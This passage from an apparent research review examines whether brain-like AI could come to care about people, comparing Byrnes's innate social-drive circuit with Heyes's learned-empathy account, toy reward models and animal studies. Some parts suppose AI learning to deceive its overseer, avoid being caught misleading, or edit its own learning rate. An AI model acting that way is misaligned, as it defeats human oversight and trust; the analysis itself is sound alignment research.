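Nobody has located the circuit's neurons. Byrnes guesses that the social attention reflex depends on a small group of cells in the hypothalamus, and that the friend and enemy neurons are probably there too. In a comment on *Social drives 2*, he wrote that the friend and enemy groups are, as far as he knows, "not yet known to science". *Neuroscience of human social instincts* suggests looking for the reflex by finding one of the inborn detectors, such as the one for faces, tracing where its fibres lead, and studying each destination in turn. A complete wiring diagram of a mouse brain would also help.

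Behaviour alone is unlikely to settle the question. Rats will free a trapped companion if they are on friendly terms with it, but Byrnes points out that they might just innately like the sound of a happy squeak. Human behaviour is even harder to interpret. One reader objected that a soldier can feel compassion for a wounded enemy, which seems to conflict with the proposed circuit. Byrnes replied that the friend-or-enemy value can flip within a second or two, depending on which aspect of a person one thinks about. The reader answered that Byrnes seemed to be adding parts to the model as he went along. Byrnes accepted that this kind of storytelling is a risk and said he thought almost no psychology experiment could decide the question. The reader had a point, because a value that changes within seconds, and that nobody can yet measure, is compatible with nearly any behaviour.

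Adam Marblestone, who heads the research organization Convergent Research and used to work on Google DeepMind's neuroscience team, has made a related case with more biological evidence. In his Asterisk essay comparing the learning subsystem to an untrained network, he argues that AI researchers have largely mastered two of their three main ingredients, network architecture and learning rules. He says they have neglected the third, the training signal, which determines what a system learns to do. Marblestone thinks much of evolution's work went into shaping such signals. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *Adam Marblestone* (2025) presents this idea as an answer to Sutskever's question about how genes could encode abstract rewards.

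Some of his evidence comes from cell types. In 2023 Fei Chen and colleagues found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. One would expect this if these areas held many specific rules and the cortex held a general learner. But these areas also control breathing, body temperature and much else that might require specialized cells, so the finding is weak evidence for social drives. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons, which send signals to different compartments of a learning centre. This supports the idea that one brain can use many separate training signals.

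Songbirds are the closest example of what Byrnes's theory needs. A young bird memorizes an older bird's song and then practises it thousands of times. Some of its dopamine neurons signal whether a note came out closer to the memorized song or further from it, though the same circuits suppress these error signals when the bird sings to a mate. So an inborn drive to copy can generate rewards from something the bird learned during its life. That solves one grounding problem, but the example doesn't show that any brain has solved the harder one, in which the learned content is another animal's feelings.

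Marblestone also cites work on social circuits in the mouse hypothalamus, but he says biologists are far from validating the details of Byrnes's theory. He thinks testing it without a better map of the brain would be "something of a fishing expedition".

### What a brain-like AI would lack

If Byrnes is right, copying the way the cortex learns would produce an AI that could become very good at understanding people's minds but wouldn't care about them. Its rewards would be whatever the programmer had written. In *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, from December 2025, Byrnes argues that such a system will have no approval reward unless programmers deliberately add one. Nobody currently knows how to write that reward. Even a correct copy might work differently in an AI, which wouldn't grow up in a human body, at human speed, among people. In *Why we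 should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he describes the default outcome for a superintelligence of this kind as a ruthless sociopath.

Rewarding good behaviour wouldn't adequately replace inborn drives. If an engineer secretly presses a reward button whenever she notices her robot following the rules, Byrnes expects the robot to end up wanting her to notice it doing so. That gives it no reason to follow the rules when she is away and some reason to deceive her. Human approval reward, by contrast, can still operate in private because it responds to a person's own thoughts, including the thought of what a friend would say.

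The argument holds only if spillover fades, as Byrnes expects, and experience can't produce concern without a dedicated reward. It also applies only to AIs that learn chiefly from rewards, as he thinks brains do. Large language models learn by imitating text from people who have approval reward, and Byrnes agrees that the models show some of the resulting behaviour. He takes no side on whether that behaviour will last as they become more capable, because he doesn't expect language models to lead to AGI.

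An engineer who built the circuit could leave out some of its worse effects. If the friend-or-enemy value were fixed above zero, the AI would always find other people's pleasure rewarding and their pain unpleasant. Byrnes finds this attractive, but he points out that the AI would read others' feelings using predictors trained on its own, so an AI that had never felt spite might fail to recognize it in others. He thinks such AIs may need a little spite, perhaps only during training. An AI's conspecific detectors also might not respond to humans.

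Marblestone is more hopeful about what biology could contribute. He suggests comparing the steering circuits of related species with different social instincts to find out which simple signals an animal needs before it can learn something like friendliness. But he adds that even a perfect understanding of how the human brain steers itself might not apply to a superintelligence.

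## The view that caring is learned from experience and culture

Other researchers think concern for others depends much more on experience than Byrnes allows. In *Empathy is not in our genes* (2018), the psychologist Cecilia Heyes argued that the tendency to feel what others feel is learned rather than inborn. In her view, people acquire it as they grow up, largely through contact with others, by the same kind of learning that makes a dog salivate at a bell.

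Heyes calls this hypothesis Learned Matching. It covers emotional contagion, which she regards as the automatic part of empathy. Slower, controlled thinking then determines what a person does about the feeling, and may lead them to comfort the other person or to be cruel. So Learned Matching could explain how a child comes to be upset by another child's crying, but not why the child would want to help.

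### How a baby could learn to catch feelings

The hypothesis requires a link between a feeling and how that feeling looks or sounds to others, which forms when the two keep occurring together. A distressed baby hears its own crying, so the sound becomes linked to the distress, and another baby's cry can later trigger the same feeling.

Facial expressions are harder to learn because babies can't see their own. Heyes thinks caregivers solve this problem by imitating the baby. If a baby frowns and its mother frowns back, the baby sees a frown while it feels bad. Older children and adults can also learn from reacting to the same event together, as when a disappointed football fan sees other fans wince.

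Babies have many chances to learn from being imitated. In the Western studies that Heyes cites, infants spend about 65% of their waking hours face to face with a caregiver. During that time, one of them matches the other's behaviour about once a minute, and in 79% of cases the caregiver is copying the baby. A baby awake ten hours a day would therefore be imitated roughly 300 times, though not all of these imitations involve emotions. Mothers copy anger and sadness as well as joy. Depressed mothers copy their babies less and their children are less empathic, as Heyes predicts, but the children may also have inherited a different temperament.

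In their first three days, newborns cry more when they hear another newborn cry than when they hear white noise, synthetic crying or a baby chimpanzee. This seems to count against the view that caring is learned, but Heyes replies that a newborn has already heard a lot of its own crying. Newborns also react less to the cries of older infants, which sound less like their own, and one study found that they cried most at recordings of themselves. It is not obvious why an instinct for responding to others would make them respond most to their own voices. A second study found the opposite, but it used recordings of the babies' own cries from 30 seconds earlier, and Heyes suspects that the other babies' cries had more effect because they were new. Heyes may be right, but the argument rests on very few experiments.

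Learned Matching also explains why animals catch emotions most readily from familiar companions. Millidge, like Preston and de Waal, emphasizes how similar the two animals are. Heyes adds that the same things have frightened and excited cage-mates at the same time. She explains emotional contagion between dogs and people similarly, since the same loud noises startle both and the same visitors please both. If shared experience can make up for a lack of resemblance, an AI very unlike a person might still learn to respond to people's feelings.

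A specialized brain response doesn't have to be inborn. Heyes (2019), in *Précis of Cognitive Gadgets*, gives the example of reading, which depends on dedicated brain mechanisms even though writing is only 5,000 to 6,000 years old. She thinks the anterior insula and anterior cingulate cortex may likewise have started out responding only to a person's own feelings and learned to respond to other people's. There is good evidence that learning shapes mirror responses to actions, but as of 2018 nobody had tested whether it does the same for responses to feelings in these two areas.

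Heyes accepts that genes contribute to differences in empathy between people. But she argues that twin studies have used measures that mix catching another person's feelings with understanding them, so the inherited part could be something else, such as how much a person enjoys company.

### Agile and fragile

Heyes calls empathy agile because adults can still relearn it. She cites a 1982 experiment by Basil Englis and colleagues, who paired the sight of another person's emotions with pleasure or distress for the participant. Empathic responses grew stronger when the other person's distress came with distress for the participant, and weaker when it came with pleasure. After just 16 mismatched trials, participants' faces and bodily reactions showed indifference, or responses that Englis and colleagues called "envious" and "sadistic". Heyes has found no evidence that people learn matching responses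 more easily than mismatching ones.

Medicine may have a similar effect over a longer period. In one EEG study, doctors' brains responded less than other people's to pictures of pain, and the difference emerged 110 milliseconds after a picture appeared. Other research has found that empathy declines during medical training.

This flexibility also makes empathy fragile. If every child has to learn it, a generation that grows up with little imitation or shared emotion might have much less of it, and Heyes warns that exposure to callous behaviour could undermine it in adults. If she is right, emotional contagion should vary a lot between cultures. A survey of more than 100,000 people in 63 countries found large differences in empathic concern, with higher scores in collectivist cultures. But people rated themselves, and empathic concern is closer to prosocial motivation than to contagion.

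People also learn empathy by watching how others react. *The social transmission of empathy relies on observational reinforcement learning* (2024), by Grit Hein's team, reports three studies with female observers. According to Medical Xpress (2024), participants rated their empathy for people in videos, saw how other viewers had responded to the same videos, and then rated their empathy for the pain of someone new. Their ratings rose after they saw empathic responses and fell after they saw unempathic ones. Conformity could explain some of this change, though the change carried over to a person the other viewers hadn't rated.

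None of these results shows that empathy was originally learned, because experience can also change inborn reactions. For example, people can learn to enjoy the burn of chillies. The adult experiments show that experience can redirect empathy, but the claim that experience builds it depends mainly on the infant evidence.

### Learning to value another's happiness

Sharing someone's distress is different from wanting to relieve it. In *Reward Association With Mental States Shapes Empathy and Prosocial Behavior* (*Psychological Science*), a team led by Yi Zhang of the University of Southern California ran four online experiments with 1,500 American adults to study how people might learn to value another's welfare.

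Participants watched a cartoon character go through good and bad moments, such as playing with a dog or falling off a bike. After each scene, a number on the screen showed what they had gained or lost. For some participants the character's happiness predicted gains, and for others it predicted losses. Participants then watched new scenes with no rewards at stake. Those who had gained from the character's happiness reported more empathy, and they also worked harder for rewards while looking at the character's positive emotions.

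In the final experiment, participants chose digital gift cards for the character. Sometimes they lost points if they chose the card the character would like. Those who had learned to link the character's happiness with gains were more likely to choose that card anyway, or hesitated longer before refusing. In *How the Brain Learns to Care*, the university's article on the research, Ileana Wachtel calls the effect "subtle but meaningful". She reports that it continued after the rewards stopped, but doesn't say for how long.

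Under the learning rule given earlier, each gain after a happy scene would have raised the value of "this character is happy". That value seems to have attached to the character's happiness itself, since it carried over to scenes that were new to the participants.

Here, the other person's happiness predicts a reward, so experience keeps confirming the value placed on it for as long as that remains true. Byrnes's objection to spillover, that further experience would correct it, therefore doesn't apply.

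The experiments can't show that association creates concern from nothing. The participants were adults who already understood happiness and presumably cared about some people. Some gained from the character's good fortune and others from its misfortunes, so part of the difference between the groups may come from a loss of empathy in the second. The gift card choice is also a weak test of whether participants wanted anyone to be better off, because a cartoon character can't use a gift card.

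### Comfort received and comfort given

Experimenters have more control over what happens to mice. Sun, Hong and Wu (2026), in *Experience-dependent modulation of prosocial touch in mice*, tested whether a mouse that receives comfort later gives more of it. They stressed male mice by restraining them for 30 minutes and then returned each one to a cage-mate for an hour. In one group, the cage-mate could touch and groom the stressed mouse. In the other, a wire mesh kept the two apart but let them see, hear and smell each other. One or two days later, the researchers stressed a different cage-mate and recorded how the previously restrained mouse treated it.

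The 24 mice that had received contact groomed the stressed partner more than the 20 that hadn't. They didn't groom unstressed partners more, and they didn't sniff or huddle more, so they hadn't simply become more sociable. In a version where the stressed partner was the original helper, the mice groomed it about as much as they groomed a different partner. The more grooming a mouse had received, the more it later gave, but other kinds of close contact had no clear relation to later grooming.

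Sun and colleagues then injected some mice with isoguvacine before the stress and the reunion. The drug dulls touch by acting on nerves outside the brain. These mice received about as much grooming as mice injected with salt water, but they later groomed stressed partners less. The drug had no such effect on mice that had been through neither stress nor reunion. The mice therefore seem to have needed to feel the helper's touch, not just smell the helper and be near it.

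The result supports a smaller role for experience than Heyes proposes. Even the mice behind the mesh later groomed stressed partners more than unstressed ones. Having comforted a partner earlier didn't make mice comfort the next one more, and Sun and colleagues infer that grooming a stressed companion is "largely innate". In their experiment, receiving comfort for one hour strengthened a response the mice already had. Earlier experience may still have produced that response, because all the mice had lived with companions for at least four weeks.

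There are other reasons for caution. Females showed no significant effect, perhaps because they received much less grooming to begin with. The people who scored the videos knew which group each mouse belonged to, and the researchers didn't test whether the effect lasts beyond 48 hours.

### Raising a machine

If concern for others comes mostly from experience, a brain-like AI would need a human-like upbringing as well as a brain-like design to acquire it. *Develop Anthropomorphic AGI to Save Humanity from Itself*, an entry for the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize, proposes an AI that resembles a brain throughout, not just in how it perceives. People would raise it much like a child, in a caring and supportive environment.

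Robotics researchers have tried Learned Matching on a very small scale. In work from 2007 that Heyes describes, a person imitated a robot's facial expressions. The robot used a camera and stored information to classify the person's expressions, and it learned to link each one with its own internal state at that moment. It then responded to laughter, smiles and frowns with matching expressions and states. So Learned Matching can work in a machine, but the engineers had supplied the categories of expression, and they hadn't given the robot any motive to cheer people up.

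A more capable AI would also need more than kind treatment. On Heyes's account, it would have to see signs of a state in people while it was in the same state itself. An AI in a datacentre has no face for its carers to imitate, and few events would please or alarm both it and them. Its designers would have to give it states that people could recognize and respond to. Zhang's results suggest that they should also give it joint projects, in which it does well when people do well. Wachtel reports the researchers' view that empathy often grows in families, classrooms and teams because people in them do well together, and that it may be harder to form where one person's gain is another's loss.

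Such an upbringing could be slow. Byrnes points out that an AI might learn so much faster than people that real-time contact with them would take up most of its training time. He suggests that it could learn largely from videos of people instead. But if Heyes is right, the AI would learn emotional contagion from watching a sad face only if it was sad too. Language models trained on human text raise a similar problem.

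### What the learning starts from

In all of these experiments, the learner already found something good or bad. Zhang's participants wanted money, Englis's felt distress or pleasure, and the mice probably found gentle touch comforting. Association can explain why a particular face or cry comes to matter, but only if something else already matters to the learner. A machine without suitable rewards could be raised lovingly and still be indifferent to others. Byrnes compares this to raising a wolf or a chimpanzee in a human family, which sometimes ends in serious injuries.

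Heyes has a good reply, because her account already allows that babies are born with some social tendencies. In her *Précis*, she argues that genetic evolution made humans less aggressive than their primate ancestors and more inclined to seek social rewards. Newborns turn their heads further to follow a face-like pattern than the same pattern upside down, and they suck harder to hear speech than to hear similar artificial sounds. They also enjoy events that happen in response to their own actions, and most such events come from people.

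Together with Zhang's findings, these general tendencies suggest how concern could develop. A baby likes it when people respond to it. If its parents respond more warmly when they are happy, their happiness predicts something the baby enjoys, and after thousands of these interactions the baby may come to value their happiness. This would not require an inborn circuit that detects other people's feelings and turns them into rewards. Nobody has followed the whole process in a child, however.

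Dogs make the reply more plausible. They descend from wolves, but after generations of selection for tameness, a dog raised in a human household turns out differently from a wolf raised in the same household. That difference is inborn, but it might be mostly one of temperament.

Under this reply, upbringing is no longer enough by itself, which brings Heyes's view closer to Byrnes's. The newborn's interest in faces and voices resembles Byrnes's conspecific detectors, and a taste for social reward overlaps with his approval reward. They still differ over whether genes must also make a friend's pleasure rewarding in itself. If Heyes's general tendencies are enough, engineers could write a reward for getting a response from people, which is far simpler than writing the compassion / spite circuit. But an AI built this way could learn to enjoy people's suffering if it grew up among rivals and gained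 when they lost.

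## Whether concern for others survives further learning

A learner that comes to care about others through experience can also lose that concern through further experience. In *Against empathy-by-default*, posted in October 2024, Byrnes argues against Millidge and Carauleanu that spillover is a mistake a brain would correct almost at once, so lasting concern must come from something else.

### Tofu and feta

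Liking tofu doesn't make an adult like feta, even though both are foods, look alike, and can be picked up with a fork. People try each food and form a separate opinion of it. Byrnes then compares eating tofu yourself with watching your friend Ahmed eat it. When Ahmed eats, you stay hungry and don't chew anything. Byrnes thinks no sane adult would confuse eating tofu with watching Ahmed eat it, any more than they would confuse tofu with feta.

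A good world model has to represent you eating tofu and Ahmed eating tofu differently because the two have different consequences. The reward model then learns from those consequences. Your own tofu brings you taste and fullness and Ahmed's brings you neither, so the reward model unlearns any value it had generalized from your meal to his. Byrnes makes the same argument about your comfort and Ahmed's.

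Byrnes accepts that spillover can happen briefly. A child who loves tofu may feel good about feta at first sight, until the first bite or until someone explains that it isn't tofu. A baby who likes hugs might enjoy seeing someone else hugged, but the baby feels no pleasant touch, so the enjoyment soon fades. He doubts that the effect on motivation would last even five minutes.

Byrnes expects the overlap in the world model to last. Some of the same neurons will represent tofu whoever is eating it, because that helps the brain make predictions. Finding neurons that respond both to one's own feelings and to other people's would therefore fit his view as well as Millidge's.

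### A model with two weights

A toy model with two features shows how the correction works. "Someone is in pain" is 1 when anyone is in pain, including the learner, and "I am in pain" is 1 only when the learner is. Each is 0 otherwise.

predicted value = *a* × (someone is in pain) + *b* × (I am in pain)

Here *a* and *b* are learned weights that start at 0. After each experience, the learner changes the weight of every active feature by the learning rate times the error in its prediction.

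At first the learner experiences only its own pain, with a reward of −1. Both features are active every time, so their weights fall together until each is −0.5 and they add up to −1. If the learner then sees another person in pain, only "someone is in pain" is active, and the predicted value is −0.5, which is spillover from its own pain.

The learner then watches other people in pain. It isn't hurt itself, so the reward is 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, each observation shrinks *a* by a tenth, from −0.5 to −0.45, then to −0.405, and to about −0.06 after twenty observations.

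The learner now underestimates its own pain, at −0.56, because *b* hasn't changed. If it is hurt repeatedly and relearns the right value, both weights fall again and *a* returns to −0.28, so new pain of its own can revive some concern for others. But another twenty observations bring *a* back to −0.03, and with enough experience of both kinds the weights settle at *a* = 0 and *b* = −1.

Now suppose an inborn circuit, like the one Byrnes proposes, supplies a reward of −0.3 whenever a friend suffers. The weights settle at *a* = −0.3 and *b* = −0.7. Both predictions are then correct, so further learning leaves the concern in place.

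| Training | *a* (value of another's pain) | *b* | Value of own pain (*a* + *b*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own pain only | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Then twenty sights of another's pain, reward 0 | −0.06 | −0.5 | −0.56 |
| Long training on both, reward 0 for another's pain | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Long training on both, reward −0.3 for a friend's pain | −0.3 | −0.7 | −1 |

In this model, the rewards alone determine the final weights. A learner that started with no spillover would also reach −0.3 if it had the inborn circuit, but it would take longer.

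One exception is regularization, which penalizes a learner for large weights to push it toward simpler solutions. Byrnes once mentioned this as a possible reason for empathy to last, but said he didn't know how it would work. If the learner in the toy model minimizes the sum of its squared errors on the two cases plus 0.1 × (*a*² + *b*²), it settles at about *a* = −0.08 and *b* = −0.84, so a little spillover is permanent. This effect is probably too weak to explain why people make large sacrifices for others.

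Feedback in real life is also messier than in the model, because another person's pain often has bad consequences for the learner. For example, a crying sibling is loud, and an injured parent can't cook dinner. Those consequences would keep *a* below zero, but the learner might only want the noise to stop and not care about the sibling.

### Generalization before and after the reward

The weights in the toy model operate after the reward signal. The learner applies what it learned from the reward to similar situations until later rewards correct it. Byrnes calls this generalization "downstream" of the reward. In *Social drives 1* he argues that brains also generalize "upstream", before the reward is issued.

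His example is the spider predictor described earlier. The predictor sets off the inborn reaction, so the thought of a hidden spider brings a real negative reward, and there is no error in the learned value to correct. If the brain instead generalized only after the reward, the thought would be unpleasant at first, but no negative reward would follow. The brain would then learn that hidden spiders are fine, and you could make the problem go away by closing your eyes.

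The same goes for friends. If the learner received the −0.3 only when a suffering friend was in view, it would stop caring about absent friends. With a predictor placed before the reward, the learner keeps receiving the −0.3 even when the friend is out of view.

But this predictor is also learned, so experience could correct it too. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, from August 2025, Byrnes suggests that it updates only when inborn detectors register a person who is actually present. At other times it would keep making predictions, but with a learning rate of zero. People would then learn what compassion responds to while they are with others, and wouldn't unlearn it when alone.

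Byrnes illustrates this with an all-powerful being who offers to buy his spouse a small bubble tea if he lets it vaporize a planet of happy aliens. He would never see the aliens, and nobody would find out. He says he would refuse because the thought of their suffering is as real a displeasure as stubbing a toe. An AI whose rewards depended only on outward events would get no penalty from that thought.

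So Byrnes's account depends on a pause in learning too, and nobody has shown that the brain pauses learning in this way.

### When training stops

Engineers can switch off an AI's learning. If they freeze the toy model after it has learned about its own pain, *a* stays at −0.5. If they freeze it after five observations of others, *a* stays at about −0.30, and after twenty at −0.06. A system whose training stops early could therefore keep some spillover that a system learning continually would lose.

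Byrnes thinks human desires keep updating into adulthood. For example, someone who finds an activity completely miserable might try it once more, but probably not ten more times. He notes that brains can also learn something once and then stop updating it, as when a newly hatched bird imprints on its parent, but he doesn't think ordinary desires work this way.

Freezing an AI helps only if its training hasn't already removed the spillover. An AI that trains among other agents will have had many chances to learn that their injuries don't hurt it. Freezing all its desires would also preserve any other mistakes, such as caring about the wrong things because they resemble it.

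Another reason Byrnes considers a general early stop too crude is that a learner may pick up a bad motive before a good one. For example, he expects an AI to learn "don't get caught being misleading" before "don't be misleading", because people who catch it react immediately. Spillover is a more favourable case because the concern comes first and the correction later. But engineers can't stop learning at a different time for each motive unless they can control updates selectively.

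An AI might also protect its own concern for others. Byrnes avoids cigarettes because he doesn't want to acquire a desire for them, and an AI that minded others' pain could similarly avoid experiences that would make it stop minding, or edit its own learning rate. It would need to understand its own mind well enough to predict the change. If spillover fades as quickly as Byrnes thinks, it would probably be gone before the AI had that understanding.

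A learner can look away from suffering without such foresight. If it does so, it never receives the zeros that would correct its strong dislike of other people's pain, so it could keep that dislike and never help anyone.

### Millidge's replies

Byrnes first raised his objection in 2023, in the comments on *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*. His example then was watching someone else eat chocolate. He added that adults do have empathy, so something must stop the correction.

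Millidge replied that the correction often does happen. People lose a lot of empathy with age and experience, and repeated exposure desensitizes them to strong experiences, both good and bad. Byrnes had suggested that someone who saw punches every day might stop cringing mostly by learning to direct attention elsewhere, since cringing is unpleasant. Millidge thought ordinary correction was more likely, because people also become less sensitive to other people's pleasure, which they would have no reason to avoid.

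Desensitization supports Byrnes's later argument more than Millidge's theory. If spillover fades with experience, it can't explain concern that persists, such as parents still minding their child's pain after twenty scraped knees.

Some reactions may last because they take little effort. If a flash in the corner of your eye has a 2% chance of preceding a blow to the stomach, Byrnes thinks it's worth tensing every time, so the brain should learn very little from false alarms. With a learning rate of 0.01 instead of 0.1, the toy model would still have *a* at −0.41 after twenty observations. He also guesses that the brain devotes about 10,000 times as many neurons to judging whether a thought is good or bad as to judging when to cringe, so its values can make finer distinctions than its reflexes. On this view, emotional contagion could last without any special mechanism, even if prosocial motivation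 couldn't.

Millidge suggested that lasting empathy could involve an extra step, in which the brain sends the prediction error to another region. That region would check whether the other person is a friend or an enemy and return real positive or negative reward. In the toy model, this replaces the reward of 0 for a friend's pain with something like −0.3, and the concern persists.

This answers the objection, but by adding a mechanism very similar to Byrnes's own. Byrnes asked how the region would recognize friends and enemies, and later described Millidge's response as "a bit vague". Another commenter predicted that training would remove any empathy that changed an agent's plans, unless evolution had built in a nudge towards it. Millidge agreed, and said that an AI's social behaviours would depend on its reward function and training data. Millidge also accepted that the effect would probably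 "wash out" under strong optimization.

The replies therefore give up the claim that a learnt reward model is enough for lasting prosocial motivation. They keep the weaker claim that overlap between self and other makes it easier to add whatever else is needed. Byrnes largely agrees, since his own circuit uses this overlap to infer what other people feel.

Byrnes has also left a little room for something like spillover. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) discusses why people take pride in their favourite subjects, such as wine. He used to think they mistakenly assumed that others shared their tastes, a mistake that a very intelligent AI would be unlikely to make for long. He now leans towards some kind of "cross-talk" between thoughts, though he is still quite uncertain. Cross-talk involves no false belief, so it could last. If it exists, he would need to explain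 why it couldn't also make another person's pain feel bad.

### Simulating other people

In the comments on *Against empathy-by-default*, Jan Kulveit said he had expected a different argument for empathy. Other people are very important and hard to predict, but everyone has a brain that is extremely good at running a human mind, so simulating others on it is an efficient way to predict them. The simulation activates some of the machinery behind one's own feelings and goals, which produces similar feelings.

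This argument avoids part of Byrnes's objection, because the brain now has a reason to keep producing the feeling. But a learner can still discount that feeling. Suppose simulating someone else's pain sets "I am in pain" to 0.2 in the toy model. Training on both cases gives *a* = 0.25 and *b* = −1.25. The learner's own pain is still worth −1, but the simulated pain is worth 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. As long as simulated pain differs reliably from real pain, the learner can learn to give simulated pain no value.

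Byrnes made a similar reply using the fork example. He thinks brains keep track of why something is good or bad. If you enjoy the feel of a fork sliding into tofu, you can reasonably expect to enjoy it with feta, but if you pick up tofu only because it tastes good, the similar feel is no reason to expect that you'll like feta. Likewise, a sociopath who sees Ahmed punched might briefly think of being punched, then remember that Ahmed's pain doesn't hurt them and carry on with the day. Byrnes accepts that the brief unpleasantness might have a tiny effect, but he thinks this can't explain why people endure torture because of empathy.

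Another commenter pointed out that simulating someone doesn't mean sharing their feelings. When this commenter makes a last-minute comeback in a strategy game, they imagine the opponent's dismay and chuckle. A different commenter thought simulating someone would be unpleasant, but that people could avoid this by not thinking about the other person, which has almost no downside if that person has no power. An AI far more powerful than people might have little need to simulate them, so this kind of empathy could fail when people most depended on it.

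The simulation argument is stronger if a simulated feeling can set off an inborn reaction, as the thought of a hidden spider can. The resulting reward would be real, and the learner would have no error to correct. Byrnes thinks many of the brain's predictors can trigger the reactions they predict. He connects this with what the writer Scott Alexander calls "trapped priors", such as a fear of spiders that can persist through thousands of harmless encounters because the brain gets no signal that its alarm was unnecessary.

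That might save part of Millidge's claim, since it requires general predictors and no circuit specifically for caring about others. But it would probably work better for alarm than for pain, because when someone else burns a hand, the signals from your own hand show that you haven't been burned. And alarm caught from someone else is emotional contagion, which people can relieve by leaving.

### Kindness that pays

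One commenter proposed that concern could last without extra circuits in a very social species, where another's welfare often predicts one's own. The reward-association experiments suggest that people can learn concern this way. In the toy model, if a teammate's pain usually comes with a loss of 0.3 for the learner, the weights settle at the same values as with the inborn circuit. But if the learner leaves the team, twenty observations without a loss shrink *a* from −0.3 to −0.04.

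Byrnes expects the same of people. He didn't drive as a child, when it was illegal and dangerous for him, but he started without hesitation once he was old enough. Someone who is kind only because it benefits them should likewise stop when it no longer does. The commenter answered that being nice is beneficial in nearly all environments, so people rarely have reason to stop.

Matthew Barnett, another participant, argued that people turn such lessons into moral principles, which outlast the circumstances in which people learned them. Byrnes objected that using a bookmark is usually a good idea too, yet nobody thinks it is morally wrong to stop. He attributes the difference to an inborn drive to follow the norms of people one admires. Barnett replied that people internalize only some useful habits as morals, perhaps those they learn in moral terms, and that doing so may help others trust them.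 That is plausible for people, but it doesn't explain why a learner would treat a moral lesson differently from a practical one. Whether an AI stayed concerned for others once it no longer needed human cooperation would depend on that difference.

### An experiment that would decide it

Researchers could test the central disagreement with an artificial agent that has a world model, a learnt reward model and a reward function that responds only to damage to the agent itself. They would let the agent learn from its own injuries, then have it repeatedly watch other agents get hurt. The others' injuries must not affect its rewards, so the agents couldn't be allowed to trade, retaliate or share tasks.

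Millidge has suggested presenting test situations during training to measure an AI's empathy. Researchers would record the value the agent assigns to another's injury and how much of its own reward it will give up to prevent one. They would also let it leave or look away, to see whether it wants the other agent to be safe or just wants to avoid seeing the injury. The agent shouldn't be trained on the test situations. During training, it shouldn't be able to avoid seeing injuries, or it might never receive the correction.

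The researchers would compare three versions of the agent. One would keep learning throughout, one would stop after learning about its own injuries, and one would keep learning but receive a reward of −0.3 whenever another agent was hurt. If Byrnes's argument is right, the value that the agent assigns to others' injuries will move close to zero only in the first version, even if its world model still uses many of the same codes for itself and others.

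If that agent instead kept accepting losses to protect others after thousands of observations, and the value had stopped falling, Byrnes would be wrong that further learning removes spillover by default. The researchers would have to confirm that its world model correctly predicted which agent would be hurt, because an agent that couldn't tell itself from others might appear to care about them. They should also repeat the test with networks of different sizes to see whether spillover grows or shrinks with capacity.

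## What mirror neurons do and do not explain

Sutskever cited mirror neurons when he argued that an AI might come to care about others. A mirror neuron is active both when an animal performs an action and when it watches another perform it. Vittorio Gallese and Giacomo Rizzolatti first came across them in 1991 at the University of Parma, while recording from macaques' premotor cortex, which prepares movements. Nautilus' *A Closer Look at the Science of Mirror Neurons* (2024) recounts how Gallese picked up some objects to show a monkey before the experiment formally began. Neurons that had fired when the monkey grasped the objects fired again as it watched him.

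The Parma group described mirror neurons in 1992, named them in 1996, and at first defined them strictly. *Mirror neurons 30 years later*, a 2022 review by Bonini, Rotunno and colleagues, including Gallese, lists the original criteria. The cell had to respond to another's action but not to the sight of an object alone. It also had to fire when the monkey acted in the dark, which ruled out a response to seeing its own hand. In about 30% of the cells, the action seen and the action performed matched closely. Such a cell might fire both when the monkey picked something up between finger and thumb and when it saw someone else use the same grip. In other cells the match was looser.

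### How the claims grew

The Parma researchers thought these cells let a monkey understand what another individual was doing. *Grasping the Intentions of Others with One's Own Mirror Neuron System* (Iacoboni, Molnar-Szakacs and colleagues, 2005) went further, claiming that mirror areas also help people understand why someone is doing something. Over the same decade, scientists and popular writers used mirror neurons to explain imitation, speech, autism, empathy and altruism. The neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran predicted that mirror neurons would do for psychology what DNA had done for biology.

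Claims about mirror neurons have spread much faster than recordings of them. Bonini and colleagues looked at 1,678 articles that cite the five best-known monkey papers and found that only 8% reported work on animals and 32% were theoretical. Most of the human studies used indirect methods such as brain scans.

Interest in mirror neurons then fell. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *What Else Is Happening to the Mirror Neurons?*, found that publications peaked at 307 articles in 2013, and Nautilus reports fewer than 150 for 2020. Gallese attributes the drop to researchers' fear that journals will reject papers that use the term. Some researchers now write about an "action activation network" instead, so the count probably exaggerates the drop in research. Several independent laboratories have replicated the monkey findings.

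### A narrow meaning and a broad one

In the broad sense, mirror neurons are any cells that respond both to something in oneself and to the same thing in someone else, whether an action, a touch or a feeling. The narrow sense covers only those in the brain's motor areas that respond to actions.

Sutskever and Millidge need only the broad sense of "mirror neuron", which is much easier to defend, and even Byrnes accepts that such cells exist. The discovery of grasping cells in monkeys therefore gives the argument about AI only a little support, and criticism of the grand claims about those cells does not weaken it much.

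Bonini and colleagues defend the broad sense. They regard mirroring as a general property of many brain areas, where circuits that mainly deal with oneself also receive information about others, and they cite evidence from birds, bats, rodents, monkeys and people. They concede that recent recordings from many neurons at once would have found far fewer mirror neurons under the original criteria.

Gregory Hickok, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Irvine, and the field's best-known critic, thinks the term "mirror neuron" has become too loose. In 2023 a Stanford team reported cells in mice that fire both when a mouse attacks and when it watches other mice fight. Hickok says these are not mirror neurons by the original definition because they are not motor cells, and he has called the expanded idea an "untestable theory". Gallese replies that mirror neurons are "alive and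 kicking". They are partly arguing about a word, but if any overlap between acting and watching counts, researchers will find mirror neurons in almost every capable brain or AI, and finding them will reveal very little about how that brain or AI treats others.

### Seeing what someone does and knowing why

Much of the dispute concerns the term "action understanding". *Unconvincing support for role of mirror neurons in “action understanding”* (Catmur, 2014) says researchers have used it for several different abilities, including perceiving a movement and working out the person's intention, which is a form of mentalizing. *Learning to understand others' actions* (Press, Heyes and Kilner, 2010) gives the example of someone in the street who raises a hand, either to hail a taxi or to swat a wasp. An observer's motor system could reproduce the movement perfectly without revealing which of these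 the person intended.

Iacoboni's team found that part of the right frontal cortex responded more to an action in a setting that hinted at its purpose than to the same action without a setting. But the scenes with a setting also contained more objects, and just seeing objects that can be picked up can activate motor areas.

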